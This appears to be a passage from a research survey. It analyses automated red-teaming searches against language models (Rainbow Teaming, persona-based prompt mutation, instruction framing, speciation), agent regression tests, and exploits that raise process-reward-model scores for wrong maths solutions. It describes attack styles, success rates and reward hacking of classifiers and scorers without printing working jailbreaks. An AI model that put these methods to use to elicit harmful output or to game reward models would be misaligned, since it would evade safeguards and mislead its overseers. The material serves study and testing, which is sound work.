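Dang and colleagues recommend ten versions because success among stored prompts peaks there. They suggest that the language model struggles to keep quality and variety high when it has to write more. The last column doesn't support that explanation. The yield per version written hardly changed, and was slightly higher at 20 and 30, so writing more versions mainly meant running more tests.

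The grid has ten harm categories and ten styles, and each iteration aims at one cell chosen at random. Fifty iterations would aim at about 40 different cells on average, whether the model wrote one version or 30. Extra versions make a success more likely in each of those cells. Dang and colleagues do not break down this test's results by harm category, so they do not show whether the kinds of failure changed.

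Success rates can also be misleading when comparing thresholds for storing a prompt. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the success rate among stored prompts from 66% to 94%, but reduced the number of stored prompts from 210 to 102. That works out at about 139 successful prompts with the low threshold and 96 with the high one. The high threshold is therefore better for building a reliable set of attacks, but the low one is better for finding as many failures as possible.

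### Mutation by persona

In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) added personas to the operator used in RainbowPlus. The language model received a description of a person and rewrote the prompt as that person might. Some personas were expert red-teamers and others were ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor. The researchers wrote four personas by hand. In other conditions, a model generated a new persona to suit each prompt, and the system kept the new persona if it matched the prompt at least as well as the current one.

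Each condition produced 2,000 prompts over 200 iterations and used the same random seed to select the starting prompts. Word diversity in the table is higher when the prompts share fewer words.

| Operator | Success | Iterations with a success | Word diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| With fixed expert A | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| With fixed expert B | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
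| With fixed user A | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| With fixed user B | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| With generated experts | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| With generated users | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Generated experts only | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Generated users only | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.66 |

Adding a persona to RainbowPlus always raised the overall success rate. Deng and colleagues write that it also always raised the share of iterations with a success, but their figures show that this share fell from 0.44 to 0.40 for one ordinary-user persona. The gains varied widely between personas, and each condition seems to have had a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

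The generated experts doubled the success rate, but the share of iterations with a success rose only from 0.44 to 0.47. A successful iteration now produced about five successful prompts out of ten, up from two or three. Most of the gain therefore came from more attack variants in iterations that would probably have succeeded anyway. Expert B made many more iterations succeed. Deng and colleagues think this persona worked because it pushed prompts towards a style that RainbowPlus already included. If so, the persona made a known approach more common rather than introducing a new one.

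Deng and colleagues also found that the words most typical of successful prompts changed with the persona. This is evidence that the phrasing of the requests changed, but they did not count the kinds of harm in the replies. Using GPT-4o to write the prompts, answer them and judge whether the answers were unsafe adds to the uncertainty. If the model fails to detect a type of harm, it may produce that harm as the target and then miss it as the judge.

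### The wording of instructions

People also shape a search through the instructions they give the attacking model. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that instructions ranged from one line to several hundred words. They took five real sets of instructions and adapted each to three areas of harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, for example, the broad version named only the area, the intermediate version named loss of life, and the specific version added a particular means.

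This gave 45 versions. One attacking model wrote 100 prompts for each version, refined them by a standard method, and tried them on five target models. Feffer and colleagues removed faulty replies, which left 20,812 attempts. A separate model judged each reply, and the table gives the success rates.

| Harm named in the instructions | Broad | Intermediate | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.153 |
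| Physical harm | 0.146 | 0.131 | 0.125 |
| Psychological harm | 0.207 | 0.160 | 0.227 |
| All three | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.173 |

More detail lowered the success rate for two of the areas, but for psychological harm the specific version did best. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a narrow target helps the attacker focus, unless the target model has strong safeguards on that subject or there is little room to search. The broad version may also be easier, because an attacker told only to look for physical harm can settle for the mildest example that qualifies. That example counts equally toward the success rate with instructions for a particular weapon, which a more specific prompt might require.

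Other features of the instructions had larger apparent effects. Success was 0.217 with examples and 0.144 without them, and 0.151 with definitions of harm and 0.187 without them. It was 0.180 for short instructions, 0.149 for medium ones and 0.192 for long ones. But the researchers did not assign these features at random. Whether a version had examples or definitions depended on which of the five original texts it came from, so other differences between those texts could explain the results. The evidence on length is also weaker than 20,812 attempts would suggest, because it comes from only 45 versions of the instructions.

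The named harm area affected the odds of success nearly as much as the choice of target model. In the statistical model, a typical change of harm area shifted the odds by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change of target model shifted them by a factor of 1.31. Feffer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment with a stronger attacker.

Here the kinds of failure did change, but largely because the researchers chose which harms to ask for. Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions limit what an exercise can find, and that finding few failures in one area is little evidence about areas nobody named. Instructions are less limiting than Mitra's menu, because a language model told to look for physical harm can still write a prompt that exposes another kind of harm, while a search restricted to a menu can't do so if the menu lacks the right entry. Both can still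 leave the same gap in a report, which is a good reason to publish the instructions along with the results.

### Attackers that lose variety

Some red-teaming methods also train the attacking model, so the variation operator changes during the search. For example, an attacker might be able to write two kinds of prompt, each exposing a different weakness, with one succeeding 40% of the time and the other 35%. Training that rewards only success pushes the attacker towards writing only the first kind. This raises its success rate from 37.5%, the average for an even split, to 40%, but the second weakness disappears from the results. A bonus for variety can prevent this, but only if it outweighs the reward lost by writing less successful prompts.

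Mitra says that attacking models tend to produce similar prompts, and Dang and colleagues attribute a loss of diversity in some earlier methods to optimisation. Both cite the problem as a reason for keeping an archive, but neither measured it in a trained attacker. An archive would help only partly, because it preserves kinds of prompt that the search found before the attacker's range narrowed but cannot store prompts that the attacker has stopped writing.

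The AutoRISE logs show a similar narrowing without any training. In the parameter arm, the agent gave three quarters of the weight to two of the nine seed techniques because they worked best on GPT-4.1. This raised its success rate, but some of the neglected techniques might have worked on another model or exposed a different harm. The search could keep testing them at a low, fixed rate. Giving 5% of the prompts to a technique that never worked would lower a success rate of 0.46 by only about two points, and those prompts would still reveal if a later version of the target became vulnerable to it.

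## Experiments that vary how a search sorts and compares its finds

A red-teaming search needs a rule to decide whether a successful prompt reveals a new failure or is another example of one it has already found. The rule affects which prompts the search keeps, which ones it builds on and how many failures it appears to have found. Several experiments change this rule or how the search compares and averages scores. Most count harmful replies, one counts wrong answers that earn a higher score, and one checks whether a set of tests detects defects planted in an agent.

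### The grid in Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied MAP-Elites to red-teaming. Its grid had ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as slang and role play, so an archive could hold at most 100 prompts. After 2,000 rounds against small Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, about 92% of the stored prompts drew an unsafe reply.

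Unlike ordinary MAP-Elites, Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell for a new prompt before writing the prompt. In each round, the system takes a random stored prompt, picks a destination cell (usually one whose current prompt works poorly) and has a language model rewrite the prompt for that cell's category and style. If the new prompt is too similar to its parent, the system drops it. Otherwise, the target model answers it, and a judge model compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The system then stores whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer in the cell.

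Choosing the cell in advance directs effort to neglected areas and avoids a classifier's errors. But the cell's label then records what the rewriting model was asked to write, which may differ from what it wrote. One of the two success measures required the reply to be unsafe in the same category the search had assigned to the prompt. About 95% of prompts passed this test on the smallest Llama 2 model, so the category labels were mostly accurate there. Samvelyan and colleagues report no similar check of the attack-style labels.

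The axes determine what counts as a new failure. If two different role-play prompts both draw advice on fraud, they fall in the same cell and the search keeps only one. Splitting role play into two styles would give the grid 110 cells and let the search keep both prompts, although the target model would be no more vulnerable.

One weakness can also fill many cells, because the categories overlap and a single prompt with slight changes may succeed under several labels. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the similarity filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but a measure of shared wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79 and the archive compressed about twice as well. The unfiltered version would therefore score higher on a count of successful cells, even though it had probably found fewer distinct weaknesses.

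The grid affected the search itself as well as the count of what it found. In another version, new prompts could be developed only from earlier prompts in the same cell, and the success rate was lower. An attack that works for one kind of crime often needs only small changes to work for another, but this version could not pass such attacks between cells.

Samvelyan and colleagues also changed how the search chooses between prompts within a cell. In one variant, a new prompt replaced the existing one if a safety classifier rated its reply as more likely to be unsafe. Many of these probabilities soon reached the maximum of 1, after which the archive hardly changed. The finished archive scored higher than the standard one under that classifier but lower under GPT-4, which was not used in the search. Samvelyan and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking. The standard version kept replacing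 prompts because its judge compares two replies directly, so there is no maximum score to reach.

They list the fixed axes as a limitation. They used other axes for other tasks, such as topic and question length for trivia questions, but never tried two sets of axes on the same task. Their results therefore cannot show what they would have found with a different grid.

### Sorting by the prompt or by the reply

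A red-teaming search can sort its finds by features of the prompt (an input-based descriptor) or of the target's response (a behaviour-based descriptor). The prompt is the genotype, so only the behaviour-based descriptor is comparable to the foot contacts that described a robot's gait.

Suppose a slang prompt and a role-play prompt both get a model to give the same instructions for making a weapon. A search that sorts by attack style counts two failures, while one that sorts by the harm in the reply counts one. If two role-play prompts get help with different harms, one with fraud and the other with stalking, sorting by style keeps only one of them and sorting by harm keeps both. A developer who wants to strengthen a model against role play needs to sort by style, but someone estimating what damage the model could do needs to sort by harm.

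Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, used one axis of each kind. A classifier assigned each reply to one of 14 risk categories, and a language model assigned each prompt to one of 11 attack styles, which gives 154 cells. Wang and colleagues trained four small attacking models, each responsible for some of the styles. The reward for a prompt was the average, over the target's replies, of

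P(requested category) × P(requested style) × P(unsafe).

If all three probabilities are 0.9, the reward is 0.73. If an equally harmful reply probably belongs to another category, lowering the first probability to 0.1, the reward falls to 0.08. The attackers therefore had to learn to produce the requested failure, because repeating an easier one would earn little reward.

Earlier methods for training attackers often measured variety by comparing the wording of prompts or their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Wang and colleagues object that prompts can differ widely by these measures and still use the same attack. The strongest earlier method they tested, GFlowNets, stored a prompt only if it was far enough from those already stored. The table compares the two methods' averages over five runs.

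| Target model | Coverage, GFlowNets | Coverage, new method | QD-score, GFlowNets | QD-score, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 96% | 80.2 | 102.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75% | 98% | 77.0 | 93.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80% | 98% | 101.3 | 130.2 |

Dividing each QD-score by the number of filled cells gives the average harmfulness of a stored prompt. For Llama, this average is about 0.70 with GFlowNets and 0.69 with the new method, and the averages in the other two pairs are also close. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from filling more cells.

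This comparison favours the new method, because the results were graded on the same grid that its attackers had learned to fill. The methods also differed in their reward and number of attackers. An ablation on three smaller target models better isolates the effect of sorting. It kept the same attackers and training rule and changed only the store of past prompts, giving each cell its own section. This raised both coverage and QD-score, and adding the reward for requested categories and styles raised them further.

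Wang and colleagues also had a model that had no role in training relabel all the attack styles. The new method kept its lead, with a QD-score of 96.2 against 71.7 on Llama. Its advantage evidently did not depend on how one particular model labels styles, but both models used the same list of 11 styles. Wang and colleagues note that a different list could change the scores and leave that test to future work.

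*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses two continuous scales instead of named categories. One measures how indirectly a prompt makes its request, and the other measures how much authority its writer claims. A language model placed each prompt on both scales, and the search divided the scales into a 25-by-25 grid. Munshi and colleagues call this grid a behavioural space, but both scales describe the prompt rather than the tested model's response.

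Two judge models rated each reply for ten kinds of harm, and the prompt's score was the highest of the ten ratings. A fraud prompt and a violence prompt with similar framing would therefore compete for one cell. A cell counted as a failure if its score was above 0.5. The number of failing cells shows how many framings work on a model, but those cells could all hold the same kind of harm.

The next table compares this search with PAIR, an older method in which an attacking model repeatedly refines a prompt. Each method had 15,000 queries per target.

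| Target model | Filled cells, MAP-Elites | Failing cells, MAP-Elites | Filled cells, PAIR | Failing cells, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 394 | 370 | 384 | 291 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 395 | 73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 366 | 0 |

On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled far more cells than MAP-Elites but found half as many failures, so ranking the methods by coverage would have put them in the wrong order. MAP-Elites had its highest coverage on GPT-5-Mini, where it found no failures.

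No method scored above 0.50 on GPT-5-Mini. Munshi and colleagues take this as a sign of strong safeguards, but the scoring may also have contributed. Their settings appear to weight the judges' votes and stated confidence equally, so 0.50 could be the highest possible score for a reply that neither judge votes unsafe. In that case, the scores are a poor measure of how close the model came to a harmful reply.

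In one ablation, Munshi and colleagues kept the grid but replaced the ten ratings with a single toxicity score. That score detects violence and hate speech well but often misses harmful content written in a neutral tone, such as misinformation or technical help with a cyberattack. On Llama 3 8B, coverage barely changed, from 63% to 62%, but the number of failing cells fell from 370 to 288. Coverage did not show this loss because the search still filled the cells. In many of them, though, it kept a less harmful prompt because the score did not pick out the more harmful one.

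### Groups that form during the search

A search can group similar prompts as it finds them instead of using a fixed grid. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) compared four ways of doing this, combining two ways to measure similarity with two ways to turn the measurements into groups. Their search treats each group as a species and uses the groups to choose parents, which is meant to stop one successful family of prompts from taking over.

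One similarity measure compared embeddings from a small model called MiniLM. The other used an inference model, which estimates whether one text implies another. The distance between prompts p and q was

d(p, q) = 1 − ½ [P(p implies q) + P(q implies p)],

so two prompts were close only if the model judged that each implied the other. Both measures used the text of the prompts and ignored the replies.

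The leader method forms each group around a leader, its highest-scoring member, and adds prompts that are close to the leader. The density method, a version of the DBSCAN algorithm, adds a prompt if it is close to any member that has enough close neighbours, so a group can grow into a long chain. For example, each of these requests might be close to the next: a phishing email, an email that obtains a password, a way past a password screen, and a way past a locked door. The density method could put all four in one group, although phishing and lock-picking have little in common. If the phishing request were the leader, the leader method would leave out the request about the locked door.

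Shelar and Desell first tried the four combinations on 3,139 stored prompts. They traced each prompt's topic from its ancestors, checked it with a third language model and reviewed 1,492 doubtful cases by hand.

| Similarity measure | Grouping | Groups | Largest group's share of grouped prompts | Off-topic members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | leader | 356 | 6% | 0.14% |
| MiniLM | density | 167 | 14% | 1.7% |
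| Inference model | leader | 463 | 2% | 6.6% |
| Inference model | density | 10 | 96% | 80.6% |

The inference model and the density method merged many topics only in combination. This happened because the inference model sometimes scored prompts on different topics as close, and the density method then joined everything on either side of such a link. The two density versions also required different numbers of neighbours, but this does not explain the result, because when both used the stricter requirement, MiniLM still produced 89 groups, the largest of which held 16% of the grouped prompts.

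Shelar and Desell loosened the inference model's threshold until it and MiniLM each linked about one pair of prompts in 200. The inference model's largest group still held 96% of the grouped prompts, so a greater number of links does not explain its size. At that rate of linking, an average prompt has about 15 close neighbours, enough to connect almost the whole collection if the links fell at random. MiniLM's groups stayed separate because most of its links joined prompts on the same topic. But MiniLM failed in the same way when its threshold doubled from 0.10 to 0.20, with its largest group also growing to 96%.

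Shelar and Desell then ran each combination ten times, along with a search that used no groups. Every run started from the same 50 prompts and tested 2,000. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the prompts and answered them. A moderation model scored how illicit each reply was, from 0 to 1, and the search reduced the score by 15% if the reply looked like a refusal. Top-50 fitness is the average score of a run's 50 highest-scoring prompts. All figures in the table are medians over the ten runs.

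| Similarity measure | Grouping | Top-50 fitness | Groups | Largest group's share | Groups with a prompt scoring at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | leader | 0.69 | 89 | 4% | 2 |
| MiniLM | density | 0.80 | 55 | 21% | 3 |
| Inference model | leader | 0.63 | 60.5 | 7% | 2 |
| Inference model | density | 0.80 | 2 | 99.5% | 1 |
| None | none | 0.60 | none | none | none |

The two density versions had the same median fitness, but their groups were completely different and their best prompts covered different subjects. With MiniLM, 21 groups had a best prompt scoring above 0.9, and these prompts covered 20 topics. With the inference model, 70 ungrouped prompts scored that high, but they covered only seven topics, and 34 of them came from one starting prompt about attacking databases.

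This contrast partly comes from how prompts were counted. A group counts once however many variants it contains, while ungrouped prompts count separately, so the 34 database prompts would have counted as one if they had formed a group. But seven topics are still far fewer than 20, and a separate analysis of the high-scoring groups also found that the inference version was concentrated on cyber abuse and fraud.

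The number of groups was a poor predictor of the number of useful finds. MiniLM with density grouping kept 55 groups in a typical run, but only three contained a prompt that scored at least 0.8. The leader method kept 89 groups, and no more than three contained a prompt that scored that high. The 50 best prompts became less varied during the search in every version, and neither grouping method consistently slowed this decline.

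Differences in fitness are much less certain than differences in grouping. Shelar and Desell estimate that density grouping improved top-50 fitness by 0.050 with MiniLM (95% interval −0.113 to 0.215) and by 0.156 with the inference model (95% interval −0.004 to 0.315). Both intervals include zero. The two density versions had equal medians, but with ten runs this is weak evidence that they perform equally well.

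Shelar and Desell warn that they compared whole configurations, not just ways of assigning prompts to groups. The leader version limited each group to 25 members and stopped breeding from the excess, as well as from prompts that had drifted too far from a new leader. The density version kept every prompt, although both versions stopped breeding from groups that were no longer improving. These other rules may affect the results more than the grouping does. The inference version with density grouping put nearly all its grouped prompts in the same group, yet its median fitness was 0.80, against 0.60 for the search without groups.

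### Failures that an average hides

The way people summarise test results can hide a failure that the tests exposed. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (Yadav, 2026) studied this with an airline's AI customer service agent. A language model read the agent's instructions, extracted 30 requirements and wrote three scenarios for each: a routine request, an edge case and an awkward but innocent customer. It also gave each simulated customer one of eight personas. Yadav treats the resulting 90 scenarios as an archive, although no search went on to improve them.

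Yadav planted seven defects in the agent, one at a time. They deleted a policy rule, reversed another, removed a tool, renamed a setting in a tool, made the agent hand every customer to a human, cut off most of its instructions, and cut off its memory of earlier messages. Yadav decided in advance to count a defect as detected if the overall pass rate fell by more than 0.10 and a 95% interval for the fall excluded zero. The generated scenarios detected one of the seven defects, and a set of 50 hand-written tasks detected none.

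Much of this result was predictable before Yadav introduced the defects. Let N be the number of scenarios, and let b be the number that involve the affected feature and passed beforehand. The defect can make at most those b scenarios fail, so the largest fall it can cause in the overall pass rate is

ceiling = b / N.

One defect removed the tool for cancelling reservations. Twelve of the 90 scenarios involved the tool, and eight of these had passed, so failures among them could lower the overall pass rate by at most 8/90, or about 0.09. That is below the 0.10 needed for detection. All eight failed, but small changes in other scenarios reduced the overall fall to 0.08. Within the 12 affected scenarios, the pass rate fell by 8/12, or 0.67, with an interval from 0.42 to 0.92.

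Writing more scenarios of the same kind would not have helped. With 180 scenarios, of which 24 involved the tool and 16 had passed, the ceiling would still be 0.09. The suite would need a larger share of scenarios about cancellations, or someone would have to look at them separately.

In the hand-written tasks, the average pass rate even rose slightly without the tool. All three relevant tasks that had passed now failed, but a net five other tasks changed from fail to pass, so the total rose from 25 to 27 of 50. Yadav repeated the test with a retail agent, removing its tool for exchanging orders. All six relevant tasks that had passed now failed, but the total rose from 20 to 21 of 48.

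For five of the airline defects, Yadav could trace which scenarios were affected. Four of the five had ceilings at or below the 0.10 threshold in both sets of tests, but only one would fall below a threshold of 0.05. Even so, lowering the threshold to 0.05 would have added only one detection, because random variation between runs was large. A high ceiling did not guarantee detection either. For example, cutting off most of the instructions had a ceiling of 0.49, but the pass rate fell by only 0.02.

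The results within affected scenarios are less certain than their intervals suggest. Yadav ran each scenario only once per version of the agent, and defined the separate scores after seeing the overall results. On the seven hand-written tasks that needed the cancellation tool, the score fell by 0.43. Yadav later ran these tasks three more times each. The damaged agent failed all 21 attempts, but the undamaged one passed only three, all on the same task, so the fall in these repeats was only 0.14. The tool was certainly broken, but the agent could rarely do most of those tasks even when undamaged. Yadav did not repeat the 12 generated scenarios. The same model also played the agent, the customer and the judge, so all three may share blind spots.

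Averages can also hide failures within a single test. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) attacked models that score each step of a solution to a maths problem. Other systems use these scores to choose solutions or in training. The researchers' search edited correct solutions to find changes that made the answer wrong but raised the overall score.

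For example, suppose a correct solution has four steps that each score 0.8. An edit makes the last step wrong, so its score drops to 0.2 and the average drops to 0.65. If the edit then adds six confident "checking" steps that score 0.95 each, the average rises to 0.83, and the wrong solution scores higher than the correct one. An evaluator that used the lowest step score would still rank the correct solution higher, at 0.8 against 0.2.

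In tests on 120 solutions with one model that scores each step, averaging the step scores allowed 44 successful exploits, the largest of which raised the overall score by 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the lowest step score instead allowed one exploit. Using the lowest score does not prevent every exploit, because an edit can rewrite the worst step or the model can score every wrong step highly. On harder problems it allowed 19 exploits, compared with 41 for averaging, but the largest gain was only about a tenth as big. With the same model and types of edit, changing how the evaluator combined scores was enough to remove most of the reward hacking or greatly reduce the gains from it.

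### A defect without an axis

Under the original rule, the generated scenarios detected only one defect, the one that made the airline agent hand every customer to a human. The agent's overall pass rate on these scenarios fell by 0.14 with this defect (interval 0.04 to 0.26). Looking only at the affected scenarios did not help, because the grid offered no good way to identify them.

The grid sorted scenarios by requirement, persona and kind, which describe the test rather than the agent's behaviour. Only nine of the 90 scenarios mentioned handing a customer over, but the defect could change any conversation. In the hand-written airline tasks, the share of conversations with a handover rose from 36% to 84%. In the retail test, no hand-written task used was marked as involving a handover, so the calculated ceiling was zero, yet the pass rate fell by 0.17. The ceiling holds only if the descriptors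 identify every scenario that a defect can affect.

The measured fall in pass rate also depended on the grading method. Some scenarios had an automatic check of the reservation system's final state, and on these checks the pass rate fell by 0.07 for the airline and not at all for the retailer. When a judge model graded the conversations, the falls were 0.22 for the airline and 0.20 for the retailer. If the correct outcome was to leave a booking unchanged, the automatic check passed an agent that handed the customer over without doing anything.

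Yadav proposes, but has not tested, adding descriptors drawn from the conversation, such as which tools the agent called and whether it handed the customer over. A tester could compute these from a run of the undamaged agent and then look for scenarios that move to a different cell. A move would show that behaviour had changed, but not that it had become worse. The variety already in the scenarios helped a little. A set of 30 routine scenarios detected none of the seven defects, while random sets of 30 that mixed all three kinds of scenario detected the forced handovers in five of 20 draws.

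### Missing failures and hidden ones

A failure can be missing from a report because no test triggered it, or because a test triggered it and the sorting or averaging then hid it, and these two problems need different fixes.

| What happened | Example | What would reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| No test triggered it | no generated scenario covered the deleted airline rule on cancelling within 24 hours | new tests, or an encoding that can express them |
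| The search replaced it | a fraud prompt loses its cell to a higher-scoring violence prompt with the same framing | a log of every tested prompt, or an axis for type of harm |
| The search merged it with others | a prompt disappears into a large group of mixed topics | regrouping the stored prompts |
| An average hid it | the missing cancellation tool | separate scores for each cell |

Only the first case always requires new tests. In the others, researchers can often recover the failure from the search's records, if it kept them. Standard MAP-Elites discards the losing prompt, so a designer who may want to change the axes later should log everything.

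Separate scores create more chances for a false alarm. If a developer tested each of Yadav's 30 requirements separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, there would be about a 79% chance of at least one. Yadav avoided this by looking only at the scenarios that the known defect affected. A developer who has edited one tool can likewise look only at the scenarios the edit affects, but one who has switched to a new underlying model can't narrow them down this way and would need to repeat the suspicious tests.

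High coverage is weak evidence that a search has missed no serious failure. Shihab and Afrin showed this with an artificial grid of 576 cells, each with a known severity between 0 and 1, in which they "repaired" every cell that a search reached. As coverage rose from 55% to 82%, the worst remaining severity stayed at 0.95, and at 96% coverage it was still 0.62. They also prove that the share of repaired cells can limit the average severity and the number of bad cells, but never the worst severity. Limiting the worst case also requires assuming that similar attacks have similar effects and that every possible attack is close to one already tested.

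Their search for exploits in the maths scorer used a grid of five types of edit at five sizes. With 45 candidates per solution, MAP-Elites found exploits in ten of the 25 cells. A search that kept only the strongest exploit found them in three, so sorting helped find more variety. But random edits and trying every cell each found exploits in 12. As with Mitra's menu of attacks, the grid was too small to need a clever search, and even a full grid would have missed any exploit that required a sixth type of edit.

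## Experiments on how environments and test scenarios are encoded

In some searches, each candidate is an environment in which an agent acts, such as a game level, a road for a simulated car or a maths problem for a language model in training. Developers use these environments to find an agent's weaknesses or to train it, and in both cases the encoding limits which situations the agent meets. A candidate can also be faulty. For example, if no driver could follow a road, we learn nothing about the car's software when the car leaves it.

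Four encodings are common. A parameter list might hold the position and size of each obstacle. A grid records what occupies each tile, and the search edits it tile by tile. A latent encoding is a short list of numbers that a trained neural network decodes into a level or a road, and the set of all such lists is the network's *latent space*. The fourth encoding is program code or plain text written by a language model, as in Yadav's scenarios for an airline agent.

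### Game levels

Schrum, Volz and Risi (2020), in *CPPN2GAN*, combined a latent encoding with the pattern-producing networks that did well on building layouts. They trained one network on existing levels from Super Mario Bros. and another on existing levels from The Legend of Zelda. The Mario network turns a list of numbers into a stretch of a level, and the Zelda network turns one into a room. An evolved pattern-producing network supplied the list for each position in the level. With MAP-Elites, this combination covered more of the possible levels than a direct encoding, which stores a separate list for every position.

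Schrum, Capps and colleagues (2021) added a third, hybrid encoding in *Hybrid Encoding For Generating Large Scale Game Level Patterns With Local Variations*. The hybrid search started with pattern-producing networks, but some children switched permanently to the direct encoding. For a dungeon of 25 rooms, the direct encoding has 425 numbers, ten for the contents of each room and seven for its doors and other features. Each encoding was run 30 times on each of four archive grids, with 100,000 new levels per run. The table gives the share of levels in the final archives that a player could finish.

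| Game and descriptors | Direct | Pattern network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mario: decoration, standing room, difficulty | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Mario: distinct segments, contrast between neighbours | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Zelda: water, walls, reachable rooms | 85% | 91% | 94% |
| Zelda: distinct rooms, backtracking, reachable rooms | 90% | 99% | 99% |

The direct encoding filled the fewest cells on the first three grids. On the last grid, the hybrid filled the most and the other two tied, but each encoding filled some cells that the others missed. Pattern-producing networks easily made dungeons with repeated or symmetrical rooms. The direct encoding had trouble repeating anything and never made a dungeon with only one reachable room, but it did well at making dungeons that required a lot of backtracking through many different rooms. An agent that gets lost among identical rooms would therefore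 probably pass most tests from the direct encoding.

The direct encoding could have expressed all of these levels, because the hybrid search can convert any network into a direct genotype that describes exactly the same level. The levels the direct encoding missed were therefore unlikely or hard to reach. The hybrid search missed some cells too. Schrum and colleagues suspect that starting from networks biased it towards patterns that later mutations could not break, and they suggest starting with a mixture of both encodings. No encoding died out in the hybrid archives, unlike in Scarton and Hagg's shared archive of building layouts.

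A path-finding program checked whether each level was beatable and gave unbeatable ones a score of zero. MAP-Elites still stores an unbeatable level if its cell is empty, so coverage includes these levels. On the last grid, even a perfect agent would fail about 10% of the levels from the direct encoding, against 1% from the others. The true figures may be slightly lower, because the program stopped after examining 100,000 states of a dungeon and might have missed some long solutions.

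### Roads

A standard test of lane-keeping software searches for a road that makes a simulated car leave its lane. The simulator rejects roads that extend beyond a square map, intersect themselves or turn too sharply. *Analysis of Road Representations in Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) observed that most earlier searches had kept the road fixed and varied the other traffic, and that nobody knew how much the choice of road representation mattered.

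The same mutation has quite different effects depending on how the genotype encodes a road. The simplest genotype is a list of points on the map. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) instead stores the direction and length of each road segment. Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres (2022), in *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for Online Test Generation for Cyber Physical Systems*, store the road's curvature at each step. Klück, Klampfl and Wotawa (2021), in *Automatic Generation of Challenging Road Networks for ALKS Testing*, store the control points that a smooth Bézier curve bends towards.

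| Genotype | Effect of changing one number |
|---|---|
| Points on the map | bends the road near that point |
| Direction and length of segments | shifts the rest of the road without turning it |
| Curvature at each step | turns the rest of the road |
| Bézier control points | reshapes the whole road |

The encoding also affects how many candidates are valid. Peltomäki and colleagues generated 5,000 random roads with each of two encodings. Only 0.36% were valid when roads were encoded as six points on the map, compared with 48% when they were encoded as five curvature values.

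Length probably explains part of this gap. The map is 200 units wide, so six random points make a road about 520 units long on average, with many chances to cross itself. The curvature roads were always 75 units long and started from the middle of the bottom edge. This encoding avoids invalid roads partly by excluding long ones, so the search also can't find failures that require, for example, a long straight before a bend.

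Peltomäki and colleagues then compared three ways of generating roads, with 20 two-hour runs of each. WOGAN, their own method, trains a network during the search to turn latent points into roads likely to cause a failure. Frenetic is an evolutionary search over curvature values.

| Method | Roads tested | Failures | Diversity of failing roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random curvature values | 338 | 8.7 | 16.4 |
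| WOGAN | 254 | 31.3 | 11.5 |
| Frenetic | 201 | 21.5 | 16.9 |

WOGAN found the most failures but the least varied ones. The diversity comparison favours Frenetic because its roads had about 20 points instead of six, so they could differ more. When Frenetic finds a road where the car fails, it also makes mirrored and reversed copies. These score as different on a diversity measure, but a car that fails on a left-hand bend and on its mirror image may have only one fault.

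*Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding* (Blattner, Kehrer and colleagues, 2024) presents Frenilla, which also evolves curvature values but uses a network trained on earlier tests to predict where the car will leave the road. Samples of its tests totalling two hours of simulation contained an average of 509 failures and no invalid roads. In a 2021 competition, Frenetic had found 20 to 25 failures, and only about half of its roads were valid.

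Blattner and colleagues took Frenetic's results from the competition instead of running it again, so the conditions differed. Frenilla's tests took only about nine seconds each, compared with about 36 seconds for Frenetic's in the experiment by Peltomäki and colleagues, so far more fit into two hours. Many were also close copies of training roads. Only about 300 of the 1,174 tests differed from every training example by more than the threshold Frenilla uses to remove duplicates. Frenilla's failure count is therefore a poor measure of how many new weaknesses it found.

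### The same search in three spaces

Humeniuk and Khomh (2025) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Representation Improvement in Latent Space for Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Robotic Systems*. The first task was to find roads that make a car leave its lane, and the original genotype was 17 curvature values. The second was to place up to three boxes so that a drone flies within 1.5 metres of one, and the genotype was 19 numbers.

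For each task, they trained two networks on 10,000 tests each and searched their latent spaces. One network learned from random valid tests, and the other from tests selected as likely to be difficult by a rule that needed little computation (roads with a sharp bend, or boxes that forced a path-planning program to take a long detour). The latent genotypes had the same length as the originals, so genotype length cannot explain the results. The table compares the best search in each space, with failures in the original space set to 1.

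| Search space | Drone | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Latent space, random examples | about 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Latent space, difficult examples | 3.6 | 4.1 |

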